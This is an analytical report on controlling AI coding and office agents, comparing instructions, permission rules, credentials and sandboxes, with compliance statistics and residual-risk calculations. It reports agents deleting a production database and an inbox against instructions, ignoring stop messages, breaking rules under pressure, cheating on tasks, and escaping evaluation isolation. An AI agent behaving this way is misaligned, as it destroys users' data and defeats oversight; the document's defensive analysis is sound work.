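Suppose an operator wants to stop an agent from deleting production data, the live records that a business depends on. The operator could write the rule in any of these forms:

| Form | What the operator does | What prevents a deletion | What it still allows |
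|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Writes "Do not delete production data" in CLAUDE.md | The model's compliance | Any deletion that the agent's tools and credentials permit |
| Permission rule | Tells the agent's software to refuse known deletion commands | The agent's software | Deletion by a command that the rule does not match |
| Credential | Gives the agent a database account that can read and change records but not delete them | The database | Overwriting records, or deleting them through another account |

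The permission rule blocks only the commands it lists. A rule that blocks the database command "DROP TABLE" will not match "python3 cleanup.py", even if that script drops every table. Requiring approval for all shell commands partly solves this problem, but *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that software checking for approval cannot infer which files a command will delete.

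The restricted credential works however the agent phrases the command, because the database checks the account's rights. But an account that can change records can still replace every customer's name with a blank. The agent may also find an administrator's password in a configuration file, or use a cloud account to delete the whole server. A read-only account would prevent the overwriting, but the agent couldn't use it for any task that changes data.

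The instruction covers the most cases. A model that follows it will also avoid blanking the records or deleting the server, although the operator mentioned neither. The value of this coverage depends on how often models follow such instructions.

### How often agents comply

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from real projects. The researchers used automatically generated scripts to check whether agents' subsequent code changes followed the instructions in rules files. They could check 2,053 instructions. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied.

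Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed another 37.3%, so that average is a poor guide to any one rule. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, which makes such extremes more likely, but the split remained among instructions that applied to at least five. An operator who checks a few rules and finds them obeyed therefore cannot assume the same of the rest.

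The percentages are rough. When Voria and colleagues inspected a sample of their scripts, only 71% tested the instruction correctly. Most of the instructions concerned code, tests and documentation, and only 18 concerned security.

Agents can also comply with a rule they have never read. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, gave four models 500 programming tasks from projects with 823 checkable policies. In one condition, the prompt included the policies' location and a request to read them first. The agents tried to fetch the policies in 29% of runs and obtained any policy text in 13%. Yet they complied with 51.8% to 63.8% of the policies that applied, depending on the model and the agent software.

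When the researchers supplied the policies in a single local file, the range rose to between 56.9% and 71.2%. The benefit varied by subject. With one of the two agent programs, compliance with rules on recording code changes rose from 63% to 90%, but compliance with rules on programming style rose only from 84% to 86%, because the models already wrote in roughly the required style. An operator therefore has to run the same tasks without an instruction to find out what it contributes. Agents also often ignored rules they had been given. At best, they met 31% of the policies on AI-assisted contributions, many of which require the contributor to disclose the use of AI.

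Those tasks rarely forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested that conflict with 12 open models and 97 office scenarios. In one scenario, the task was to make a payment that still lacked a required signature. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document the agent had to consult. In half the runs, the software also told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work if it stopped early.

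| Share of runs in which the agent broke the rule | Rule in the user's request | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. Violation rates varied widely by model, with GLM 5.3 breaking document rules in 1.0% of runs under pressure and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

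Lee and colleagues did not test rules files. Claude Code presents CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, so the file may work more like a rule in the user's request, but an operator would have to test whether it does.

The more rules a model is given, the less likely it is to follow all of them, because each rule adds another chance of a lapse. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of realistic instructions for agents, averages 14 constraints per instruction. A model that followed each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 14 only 49% of the time. With 80 rules, the figure would be below 2%. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of five models, where almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80 rules.

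That measure is stricter than most security plans need, because breaking a formatting rule does no harm. But compliance with individual rules can also fall as rules are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a test of 20 models with between 10 and 500 rules, in which the strongest models' compliance stayed steady up to a point and then fell more sharply. Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, partly because extra text makes the model follow the instructions that matter less reliably.

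### Long sessions and conflicting text

Compaction tends to preserve what the agent needs to continue its task, which often doesn't include prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the summaries omitted about one rule after the first compaction and about two by the tenth, even though the model had explicit instructions from the software to preserve constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

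The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Many security rules are of the second kind. A lost rule is not necessarily broken, though, and in the programming task the cheating began before the first compaction.

Conflicting text can weaken an instruction that is still in the context. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose stored memory still contained withdrawn policies. When the prompt explicitly prohibited an unsafe action, the agents still chose it in 12.9% of trials. Most of these failures came from one scenario, deleting backups, where the rate was 46.1%, compared with 4.6% across the other four scenarios with a prohibition.

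The backup scenario differed from the others in two ways. Its prohibition allowed an exception with written approval from the chief information security officer, and its withdrawn policy claimed to take precedence. The study cannot show which of these mattered. Still, an operator who wants a firm rule might do well to leave out exceptions and have a person handle the rare cases that need one.

### The Replit database

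In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (post reproduced by The Stack). Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which he called unacceptable (post reproduced by LatestLY).

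The two first-hand accounts agree on the deletion, but some headlines made the loss sound worse than it was. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin later explained that the application was a demonstration, although real data had been deleted and he had lost about 100 hours of work. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. Tom's Hardware reports the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation also warrants caution, since a model can generate a plausible reason afterwards without any record of what caused its action.

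Replit had been using the same database for previews, testing and production, so an agent working on the application could reach live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company responded by making automatic separation of the development and production databases standard for new applications. Changes go to the development database, and a developer has to move them into production manually, so the safety of production data no longer depends on the agent obeying a freeze. Replit also planned to let the agent help with those moves, which could bring back some of the risk.

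Fortune (2025) reports that Masad also announced a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes without putting live code at risk. This is a configured control because it protects only users who select it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email without permission. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". These instructions had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction in the process.

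The screenshots show that she sent messages at 6:02 and 6:03 pm telling the agent to stop, while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there.

Yue's posts are good evidence of what happened, but compaction is her own diagnosis, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. They may not have reached the model before its next command, or the model may have failed to follow them. Either way, a stop message in the chat is another instruction to the model, so an emergency stop has to end the process or cut off the agent's access.

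An experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) makes Yue's diagnosis plausible. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and a similar instruction. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it made unapproved deletions in 30 of the 100.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email without approval in two of those. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was an important cause but not the only one.

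Wang and colleagues also built software that stores such constraints separately and adds them back after each compaction. In their wider tests, ordinary compaction methods kept 17% of constraints on average, while the new software kept more than 90%. The software delivers the rule to the model more reliably, but the 13 sessions show that a model can break a rule it has just received. Giving the agent read-only access to the mail account would have prevented the deletions in both Yue's case and the experiment.

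### A request or a boundary?

Some practitioners conclude that an instruction should not count as a boundary at all. Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, complains that agents can disregard rules and memory files, which "just add text". Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its models appearing obedient, also calls an instruction the wrong tool for preventing something that must never happen. It warns that Claude may break a rule under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or because of a prompt injection.

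An agent that follows a written instruction 99% of the time still has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 independent situations.

The opposing view is that trained obedience is real, measurable and improving, and that it covers situations no rule anticipates. There is good support for the claims that it is real and measurable. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, changing only the model could reduce violations from most runs to almost none. The claim about unanticipated situations is also persuasive, because nobody can list every command that might destroy data. Even DAPLab's proposed remedies are mostly further instructions, such as having the agent find the relevant policies and put them at the top of the prompt.

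The claim that newer models comply better is less well supported. GPT-5.4's summaries omitted fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex's. But when Dang and colleagues left agents to find the policies themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, had the lowest compliance of the four models. A newer model may be better at solving problems without being better at following a particular rule.

The sceptics are right that a written instruction is not a security boundary. If one deletion would be unacceptable, the operator should assume that the instruction will fail and restrict the agent's access. Instructions can still help prevent accidents, however. An operator who cannot restrict every route to a harmful action is better off with a model that avoids it in 99% of cases than with one that avoids it in 60%.

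### Recording an instruction in a plan

A plan should classify a model instruction as close to an advisory control and list it separately from any permission rule or credential that enforces the same policy. The entry should give the instruction's exact wording, where it is stored, the versions of the model and agent software, and a measured compliance rate. Factual statements in a prompt also need checking, because Anthropic's evaluation prompts included the false statement that the models had no internet access.

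To measure the rate, the operator can build a copy of the system with invented data and give the agent tasks that it can complete only by breaking the rule. Some runs should continue past several compactions, and some should include documents that contradict the rule. Running the same tasks without the instruction shows how much difference the instruction makes.

If an agent breaks a rule in none of n independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 trials. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If Wang and colleagues had stopped before compaction, they would have recorded no violations in 100 sessions, just as Yue saw no warning signs with her small inbox.

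The entry should therefore state how long the test sessions were and whether they included compaction and conflicting text. It should also say that the result expires when the model, the compaction method or the rest of the rules file changes, after which the operator should repeat the test. If the vendor can update a model without changing its name, the operator should either pin the version or repeat the test on a schedule.

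## How is the remaining risk worked out when a plan mixes the three types?

To work out how often attacks will get past every control in a plan, an operator has to combine figures that each describe a single control, such as the measured compliance rate for an instruction or the miss rate for a scanner. These controls depend on different things. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, is a useful first example because OpenClaw's threat model lists nine controls there and rates each one.

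### Nine controls on one marketplace

The ratings below come from OpenClaw. The types apply to the people who run the marketplace.

| Control | Effectiveness rating | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old | Medium | Automated |
| Cleaning of file paths | High | Automated |
| Check that uploaded files are text | Medium | Automated |
| 50 MB limit on an upload | High | Automated |
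| Required description file | Low | Automated check that the file exists; advisory in effect |
| Scan for known patterns of abuse in code | Medium-High | Automated |
| Review by a language model | Medium-High | Configured |
| VirusTotal scan | High when enabled | Configured |
| Moderation status | Medium | Partly human: a moderator may review the skill |

OpenClaw calls the description file "informational only". ClawHub requires each skill to have one, but the file protects only people who read it and notice a problem, and a malicious publisher can write whatever will reassure them.

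Averaging these ratings would be meaningless because they concern different threats. OpenClaw rates the size limit "High" because it stops large uploads from exhausting the marketplace's resources. It gives path cleaning the same rating because it keeps a skill's files inside the skill's own folder. Neither would stop a small skill that keeps its files in its own folder but tells the agent to email its owner's passwords to a stranger. For malicious skills, OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* lists only four of the nine controls as current mitigations: the account-age rule, the pattern scan, the language-model review and VirusTotal.

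Scanning can also end in advice. When OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal scan, it said that ClawHub would block any skill the scan found malicious but leave suspicious skills available with a warning. In Koc's snapshot of 31 May 2026, the marketplace's combined verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 of 67,453 public skills and "malicious" for 206. The true ratio of suspicious to malicious skills may be less extreme, because moderators may already have removed some malicious skills from the public list. More than a third of public skills carried a verdict that leaves the decision to the user.

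### Why the threat is still critical

Despite these controls, OpenClaw rates malicious skills as high in likelihood and critical in impact. The four relevant controls are all meant to discourage or detect harmful skills before anyone installs them. Once installed, a skill runs with the agent's privileges and no sandbox, so it can read the same files and use the same accounts as the agent. Huang, in an analysis for the Cloud Security Alliance, also rates the problem as critical.

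Better scanning would therefore reduce how often a malicious skill gets through, but not the harm it does afterwards. OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* rates the residual risk of a skill evading moderation as "Medium", while the entry for a malicious skill being installed has "High", because the skill then runs with the agent's privileges. OpenClaw lists a sandbox for skills among its most urgent recommendations. Operators who turn on the existing sandbox limit what the agent and any malicious skill can reach, but the skill can still reach everything left open to the agent.

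ClawHub scans each new version of a skill, but OpenClaw warns that an automatic update may install a malicious version before the review finishes.

It is hard to tell how the project arrived at its overall ratings. Its risk matrix rates the risk from poisoned updates as "Medium", but the detailed entry rates the residual risk as "High". Controls should not increase a risk. Two other threats in the matrix have high likelihood and medium impact, but one has a risk level of "High" and the other "Medium". The document is a draft, and there may be good reasons for these differences that it does not record. A calculation lets readers see and dispute each assumption.

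### Multiplying the failure rates

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each installation of an agent faces 100 attempted attacks a year, and that an attack succeeds only if it gets past three controls:

- An automated filter fails 1% of the time.
- A configured restriction works 99% of the time where someone has set it correctly, which is the case on 70% of installations. On the other 30% it does nothing.
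- Users follow a piece of advice 60% of the time, and following it always stops the attack.

Across all installations, the configured restriction works 0.7 × 0.99 = 69.3% of the time, so it fails 30.7% of the time. The advice fails 40% of the time. If the three controls fail independently of one another, the expected number of successful attacks per installation is

100 × 0.01 × 0.307 × 0.4 ≈ 0.12 a year

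or about one every eight years. Removing each control in turn shows how much the plan relies on it.

| Controls in place | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.12 |
| No advice | 0.31 |
| No configured restriction | 0.40 |
| No automated filter | 12 |

The filter reduces the risk most because it fails only 1% of the time. An automated scanner that missed 40% of attacks would reduce the risk no more than the advice does.

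These are numbers of attacks, but the remaining risk also depends on how much each one costs. If a successful attack costs $50,000 on average, 0.12 successes a year give an expected annual loss of about $6,000. A sandbox that reduced the damage from each attack to $5,000 would cut this to about $600. It would cut the loss by the same 90% even if the estimates for the other three controls were badly wrong, which is a strong argument for limiting damage as well as preventing attacks.

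### When controls fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if an attack that gets past one control is no more likely than any other to get past the rest. Controls often fail together because they depend on the same thing. On ClawHub, the language-model review and the VirusTotal scan both need keys and settings from the marketplace's operators, so one configuration mistake could disable both.

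One control's result can also affect how people respond to another. ClawHub shows the scan result on each skill's page, and OpenClaw warns users that a clean result does not mean a skill is safe. If a scanner misses a malicious skill, the user sees a clean result just when caution matters most. If the filter in the example is a scanner, and users follow the advice only 20% of the time after seeing a clean result, the expected number of successful attacks doubles to 0.25 a year.

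Scanners that flag different skills can still miss the same ones, so disagreement between them doesn't show that they fail independently. In Koc's data, only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three scanners, and no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. *Context Matters* (2026) also reports low agreement among five scanners, on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. But none of Koc's three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs, so a skill that misbehaves only then could get past all of them.

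Without information about how failures overlap, the three failure rates in the example give only a range for the number of successful attacks a year. At worst, every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the other two controls, and one attack a year succeeds. At best, another control stops every attack that the filter misses, and none succeed. The figure of 0.12 is correct only if the failures are independent.

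Even a rare shared cause can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose that in 0.5% of attempts the attacker has a stolen administrator's password that defeats all three controls, while each control's overall failure rate stays the same. Those attempts alone produce 0.5 successes a year, and the total rises from 0.12 to about 0.56.

### The average installation does not exist

The 30.7% failure rate for the configured restriction is an average across installations, not the rate on any one of them. The restriction fails 1% of the time on a correctly configured machine and every time on a misconfigured one.

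| Installation | Share of installations | Calculation | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set correctly | 70% | 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Set wrongly or switched off | 30% | 100 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

On average, a misconfigured installation suffers 100 times as many successful attacks as a correctly configured one. Its chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 33%, compared with 0.4%. If 300 of 1,000 installations are misconfigured, those 300 would suffer 120 of the roughly 123 successful attacks expected each year.

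One remedy is to report how widely the risk varies. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a risk score for an agent's actions and calculates a variance alongside the average. It recommends looking for outliers when the average is low but the variance is high, because one or two items may then account for most of the remaining risk. Its average covers the contexts and kinds of risk involved in a single action, but the same check works for installations. In the invented example, the standard deviation is 0.18, larger than the average of 0.12.

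The average is even less useful because attackers can look for the unprotected machines, as they can with exposed gateways. If they direct the same 100,000 attempts at only the 300 misconfigured installations out of the 1,000, they can expect 100,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.4 = 400 successes, more than three times as many as before. That is about 1.3 a year for each misconfigured installation.

Some mistakes, such as leaving an agent's sandbox off, are harder to find by scanning the internet. But an attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need to find them, because the skill will work wherever people install it without adequate protection. MITRE suggests that the most dangerous attacks on OpenClaw may exploit trust, configuration and autonomy more than low-level bugs.

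An operator should therefore calculate the risk for the machines in the plan. If a check shows that the restriction is working, the estimate is 0.004. If nobody has checked, 0.4 is the safer figure to plan with, even if most other operators have set the restriction correctly.

### What "implemented" leaves out

MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to AI agents, works out residual risk in three of its ten phases:

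1. In phase 7, mitigation planning, a team chooses controls for each threat. It rates their effectiveness and cost, and marks each control as "Implemented", "In Progress", "Identified" or "Will Not Action".
2. In phase 8, code validation, the team looks for each control in the source code and the configuration. It records whether the control is fully implemented, partly implemented or missing, and cites the files and line numbers.
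3. In phase 9, residual risk analysis, the team starts with the severity and likelihood of the threat, then takes account of how effective the controls are and whether they are in place. It names an owner for each risk that it accepts or defers. It reviews critical risks every month and low ones every year.

Phase 8 is valuable because it exposes controls that are planned but not implemented. A team that cannot see the source code has to treat the controls as only planned, unless the vendor or an outside auditor supplies evidence that they exist.

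Source code is better evidence for an automated control than for the other two types. OpenClaw's sandbox, a configured control, is in the source code whether or not an operator has turned it on. MAESTRO also tells teams to check the configuration, but a check of one machine does not cover the others, and the settings may change the next day. A team might mark an advisory control "Implemented" as soon as it has published the advice, although MAESTRO defines the word as "in place and functioning".

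The scoring formula makes this problem worse. In MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a team calculates

effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The risk level runs from 1 for low to 4 for critical. The implementation status is 0 for a missing control, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a full one. A critical risk with a partly implemented control scores 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, equivalent to medium. With a fully implemented control, it scores zero.

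The formula has no term for how well a control works. If a threat has several controls, only the highest status counts. In the invented example, a team could mark all three controls as fully implemented and get an effective risk of zero. It would get the same score after removing the automated filter, although the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.12 to 12 a year.

MAESTRO partly guards against this mistake. It tells teams to lower the status to "partial" if a control covers only part of a threat, and it describes the formula as a starting point for setting priorities. It also warns that a threat with a score of zero may still carry residual risk if a control rests on an assumption, such as nobody changing the firewall rules. Every configured control rests on such an assumption, so the assumption should appear beside the score.

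MAESTRO also calls for teams to flag any threat that has only one control. This is a useful check, but two scanners that need the same key would appear as two separate protections in a simple count.

### A row in the register

MAESTRO's *Templates* provides separate forms for controls, code validation and residual risk. A small team can put the essentials in one row of a register, shown here with invented entries and one field per line.

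| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A malicious skill reads passwords stored on the host machine |
| Control | OpenClaw's sandbox for the agent's commands |
| Type | Configured; off by default |
| What must hold | Sandbox mode is "all"; commands must run in the sandbox; no elevated commands; no access from the sandbox to folders that contain passwords |
| Evidence | A harmless test skill tried to read a dummy password file on all 12 machines; the sandbox blocked it on 11 |
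| Owner | A. Novak, IT operations |
| Last check | 5 October 2026; repeat every month and after any update or change of settings |
| Residual risk | Medium on 11 machines, where a skill can still misuse the agent's accounts; critical on the twelfth until Novak corrects its settings |

The most useful addition to an ordinary register is a field listing the conditions that must hold. Novak can use it to see what to check, and everyone else can see which changes could remove the protection. The evidence comes from trying to do what the control should prevent.

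The residual risk has two values because an average would hide the machine that needs attention. It also depends on the other controls for the same threat, so the team should reassess it whenever one of those controls changes.

The same fields work for the other types. For an automated control, the conditions might be that every upload passes through the check and that the machine runs a version without known flaws. For an advisory control, the row should name who has to act and when. Good evidence would be the share of planted harmful requests that those people refused.

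### Strong, partial and limited protection

Published ratings can help fill in a register, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. It rates safeguards against particular attacks, and only where a source explicitly linked the safeguard to the attack.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | The safeguard addresses the core of the attack and leaves little success for the attacker under the tested assumptions |
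| Partial | It meaningfully reduces success or harm, but leaves important bypasses, uncovered stages or restrictive assumptions |
| Limited | The protection is weak, indirect, brittle or highly dependent on assumptions |
| Not evaluated | A source links the safeguard to the attack, but nobody has tested that pair |

This scale is more demanding than the other two because Truong-Le and colleagues require a direct test of the safeguard against the attack. OpenClaw rates each control against the threat it addresses, so the "High" for its size limit doesn't measure protection against malicious code. MAESTRO gives a "High" to a control that largely eliminates a threat or reduces it to an acceptable level, but a team can assign that rating from its own judgement.

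One paper found 660 pairs of attack and safeguard, of which 382 had not been evaluated. It rated protection as strong in 32 of the other 278, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Fewer than 5% of all the pairs therefore had evidence of strong protection.

These shares describe the research literature, where a safeguard tested in many papers will have been counted many times, so they do not mean that a typical operator's controls have an 11.5% chance of being strong. The ratings also involve judgement. Before settling their disagreements, the two people who classified the safeguards agreed on what each one directly protected in only 41% of the cases they could compare. The agreement figures for the main fields do not cover the strength ratings.

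The review also shows a shortage of the kind of control that ClawHub lacks. Of the 452 safeguards reviewed, 247 aimed to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them, but only 48 aimed to contain the damage. Another 14 repaired compromised systems, and two supported recovery after an incident.

A "strong" rating does not give an operator a failure rate to multiply, and for a configured control it usually assumes correct settings.

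When nobody has tested a control, an operator can calculate the remaining risk twice, once with the claimed failure rate and once assuming the control gives no protection. In the invented example, doing this for the advice gives a range of 0.12 to 0.31 successful attacks a year. Doing it for the automated filter gives a range of 0.12 to 12, so the operator should test the filter first.

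## When should advice become a setting, or a setting become enforcement?

An operator who finds that a control fails too often can add another one or make the existing one depend on fewer people. There are five steps along that second route:

1. **Advice:** people read a recommendation and follow it.
2. **Optional setting:** the software includes the control, but it starts off.
3. **Protective default:** the control starts on, and an operator can turn it off.
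4. **Locked setting:** an administrator sets the control, and users cannot change it.
5. **Fixed behaviour:** nobody can switch the control off.

Advice is an advisory control and fixed behaviour is an automated one. The three steps between them are configured controls, but they fail in different ways.

### Limiting an agent's network access

An agent that can reach any internet address can send stolen data anywhere. The table shows all five steps for one measure against this, limiting the addresses the agent can reach.

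| Step | What limits the agent | Who must act | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A guide recommends blocking every address the agent doesn't need | Each operator, who has to build the restriction | Operators never read the guide, or put the work off |
| Optional setting | The software can enforce a list of permitted addresses | The operator, who turns the list on and fills it in | The list stays off, or conflicts with other software |
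| Protective default | The agent starts with no network access beyond its model | The operator, who adds addresses as tasks need them | After a few interruptions, the operator permits everything |
| Locked setting | A company administrator sets one list for all staff | The administrator, who maintains the list and answers requests | A mistake in the list affects everyone, or staff move to an agent that nobody manages |
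| Fixed behaviour | The vendor runs the agent where the only route out leads to the model | The vendor, when building the product | The isolation has a flaw, or an attacker misuses the one open route |

Even a willing operator can have trouble turning a setting into enforcement. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, added a sandbox called nono to two coding agents. Claude Code could not connect to the model until he also permitted addresses belonging to Datadog, the monitoring company. On OpenAI's Codex, nono's filter for web domains conflicted with network software built into the agent, and he never got the filter working.

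A list can also allow too much even when every entry on it is necessary. An agent that is allowed to contact GitHub to fetch code may also be able to upload a company's files to an attacker's GitHub account. Locking the list does not prevent this, because GitHub is meant to be on it.

The best next step depends on why the current control fails. If operators don't know that a setting exists, a protective default will help most of them. If they turn it off because it blocks their work, it is better to correct the list first, since a lock will mainly produce complaints and workarounds. If an attacker who controls the agent could change the setting, it needs to be stored where the agent can't change it, regardless of who else can.

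### Making a setting more dependable

An operator can also keep the choice of addresses and check that it has taken effect. Anthropic took this approach after its evaluation incidents, asking its partners to verify isolation before each run. Huang's *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026) describes how such a check might work.

A short script runs inside the agent's container before the agent starts. It tries to reach three addresses that should be blocked: a public DNS server, the Python package registry PyPI, and GitHub. If any of them responds, the run stops. Huang observes that people test the permitted addresses but forget to test the forbidden ones. He limits each attempt to three seconds because an engineer will soon disable a check that hangs.

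This script treats every failed connection as evidence of a block, so it would also pass on a machine that lacks curl, the program it uses to connect. An operator should therefore run it once in an environment with open internet access and confirm that it raises the alarm. The script tests only three addresses over one protocol, and it would probably have passed before the OpenAI incident, in which the models got out through an unknown flaw.

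Huang's second proposal is to generate the firewall rules and the prompt's description of the model's environment from one file, so that an edit to the file changes both. This is meant to prevent a mismatch like the one in Anthropic's evaluations. The method fails if somebody adds a sentence to the prompt by hand. Huang's sample file also keeps the statement about internet access and the list of permitted addresses in separate fields, which could contradict each other. A test in the same file should catch the contradiction, but deriving the statement from the list would be simpler.

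A firewall check at the start of a run won't catch an address that someone allows an hour later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the US cyber security agency, and four other agencies, warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep using one that should have lapsed. The agencies recommend logging changes to identities and privileges and auditing them regularly for drift. For network access, a scheduled program could compare the live firewall rules with an approved copy and report any difference. Someone then has to restore the old rules or approve the new ones. Otherwise the approved copy goes out of date, and people learn to ignore the reports.

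Finally, the software should refuse to start the agent if a check fails, so that somebody has to fix a problem that would otherwise go unnoticed. The openskynet script instead switches the sandbox off when set-up goes wrong. The drawback of refusing to start is that a faulty check can stop everyone's work.

Gore found a gentler method for sandboxing. When his agent starts, it checks for an environment variable, a named value that nono sets inside its sandbox. If the variable is missing, the agent relaunches itself inside the sandbox, and the user can keep working. But a script could set the variable by mistake, and the agent would then pass the check without a sandbox, so an operator should also occasionally test the sandbox by trying to read a forbidden file.

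### What agent developers do

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for users. Each developer analysed one risk that their team had tried to reduce and described the controls. The table shows how many described each of the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Developers out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
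| Checks on the agent's actions or results, often by another model | 14 |
| Ordinary software practices such as testing, monitoring and backups | 14 |
| Traces, explanations or sources that users can see | 13 |
| Filters on data entering or leaving the agent | 11 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| Human approval or revision of actions | 7 |
| Time limits on actions | 3 |

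These are minimum figures, since a developer who discussed one risk may use other safeguards against other risks. They still suggest that teams often start by limiting the agent's autonomy. One developer had replaced an adaptive agent with a predefined workflow, and another had hard-coded parts of the agent to steer its recommendations.

Many of the safeguards depend on a language model. Developers typically wrote an agent's limits into its prompt, and one concluded that such constraints are "not really constraints". Seventeen developers worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent, often because a second model did the checking. Thirteen said mature controls for agents did not yet exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks.

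All 35 worked for one company and had experience of reducing risks in agents. Developers elsewhere may do less.

### Controls that arrive with the agent

A company with hundreds of developers cannot rely on each of them to set up a sandbox. Gore wanted to find out whether a security team could deliver controls inside the agent's harness, which is all the software around the model. He assumed a user with no special security knowledge who lets the agent do anything.

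He ran 23 tests on Claude Code and Codex, first as installed and then with controls added. He then built SHarD, a version of the open-source Pi agent that installs with its controls in a single command. A pass scored 1, a partial failure 0.5 and a failure 0. The number of tests in each category can be worked out from his scores.

| Control | Tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after | Pi, then SHarD |
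|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious content | 9 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% | 37.5%, 44.4% (SHarD has no filter) |
| Skill scanning | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% | 58.3%, 100% |
| Ban on deletion commands | 2 | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 50.0%, 100% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% | 66.7%, 100% |

The content filter reacted in only one of its nine tests. It also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as a prompt injection and broke the scan, so Gore left the filter out of SHarD. The other three controls were practical to distribute.

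The perfect scores show that the controls switch on and do something useful, but not how well they resist attack, because Gore designed the tests as basic functional checks. SHarD passed all 14 tests of its three controls, but a control that failed 19% of the time would still pass all 14 about once in 20 attempts if the tests were independent.

One command installs all three controls, but they also differ in what they depend on. The operating system enforces the sandbox, and neither the agent nor any program it starts can lift the restrictions during a session. The ban on deletion is a hook that looks for the commands "rm" and "rmdir", and Gore acknowledges that an agent can get round it by deleting files another way. Skill scanning is closer to advice, because it relies largely on written instructions for the model to have a skill scanned before loading it.

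The package as a whole is a protective default. Its rules are stored in files on the user's machine, where the user can edit or delete them. A company that wanted a locked setting would also have to control those files and stop staff from running other agents.

### What enforcement costs

Enforcement blocks some legitimate work, as the tests of FORGE showed. Twelve of the 35 IBM developers described a similar trade-off between safety and performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. Checks can also be slow. SHarD took between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds to complete the skill-scanning tests, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without the scanner.

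Developers mentioned maintenance more than any other drawback, with 22 of 35 citing engineering work. Goel points out that access policies have to be comprehensive, and that a mistake in one can either break the agent or create a new vulnerability. Exceptions add to the work. If an administrator needs ten minutes to consider each request for a new address, and 200 developers each make one request a year, the requests take about 33 hours a year. If each developer makes one a week, they take about 33 hours a week, which is nearly a full-time job.

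When requests take too long, people look for workarounds. They may copy confidential files to a personal laptop and run an agent there, where the company has no controls. A large share of Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed, which shows how readily users remove an obstacle when the software lets them.

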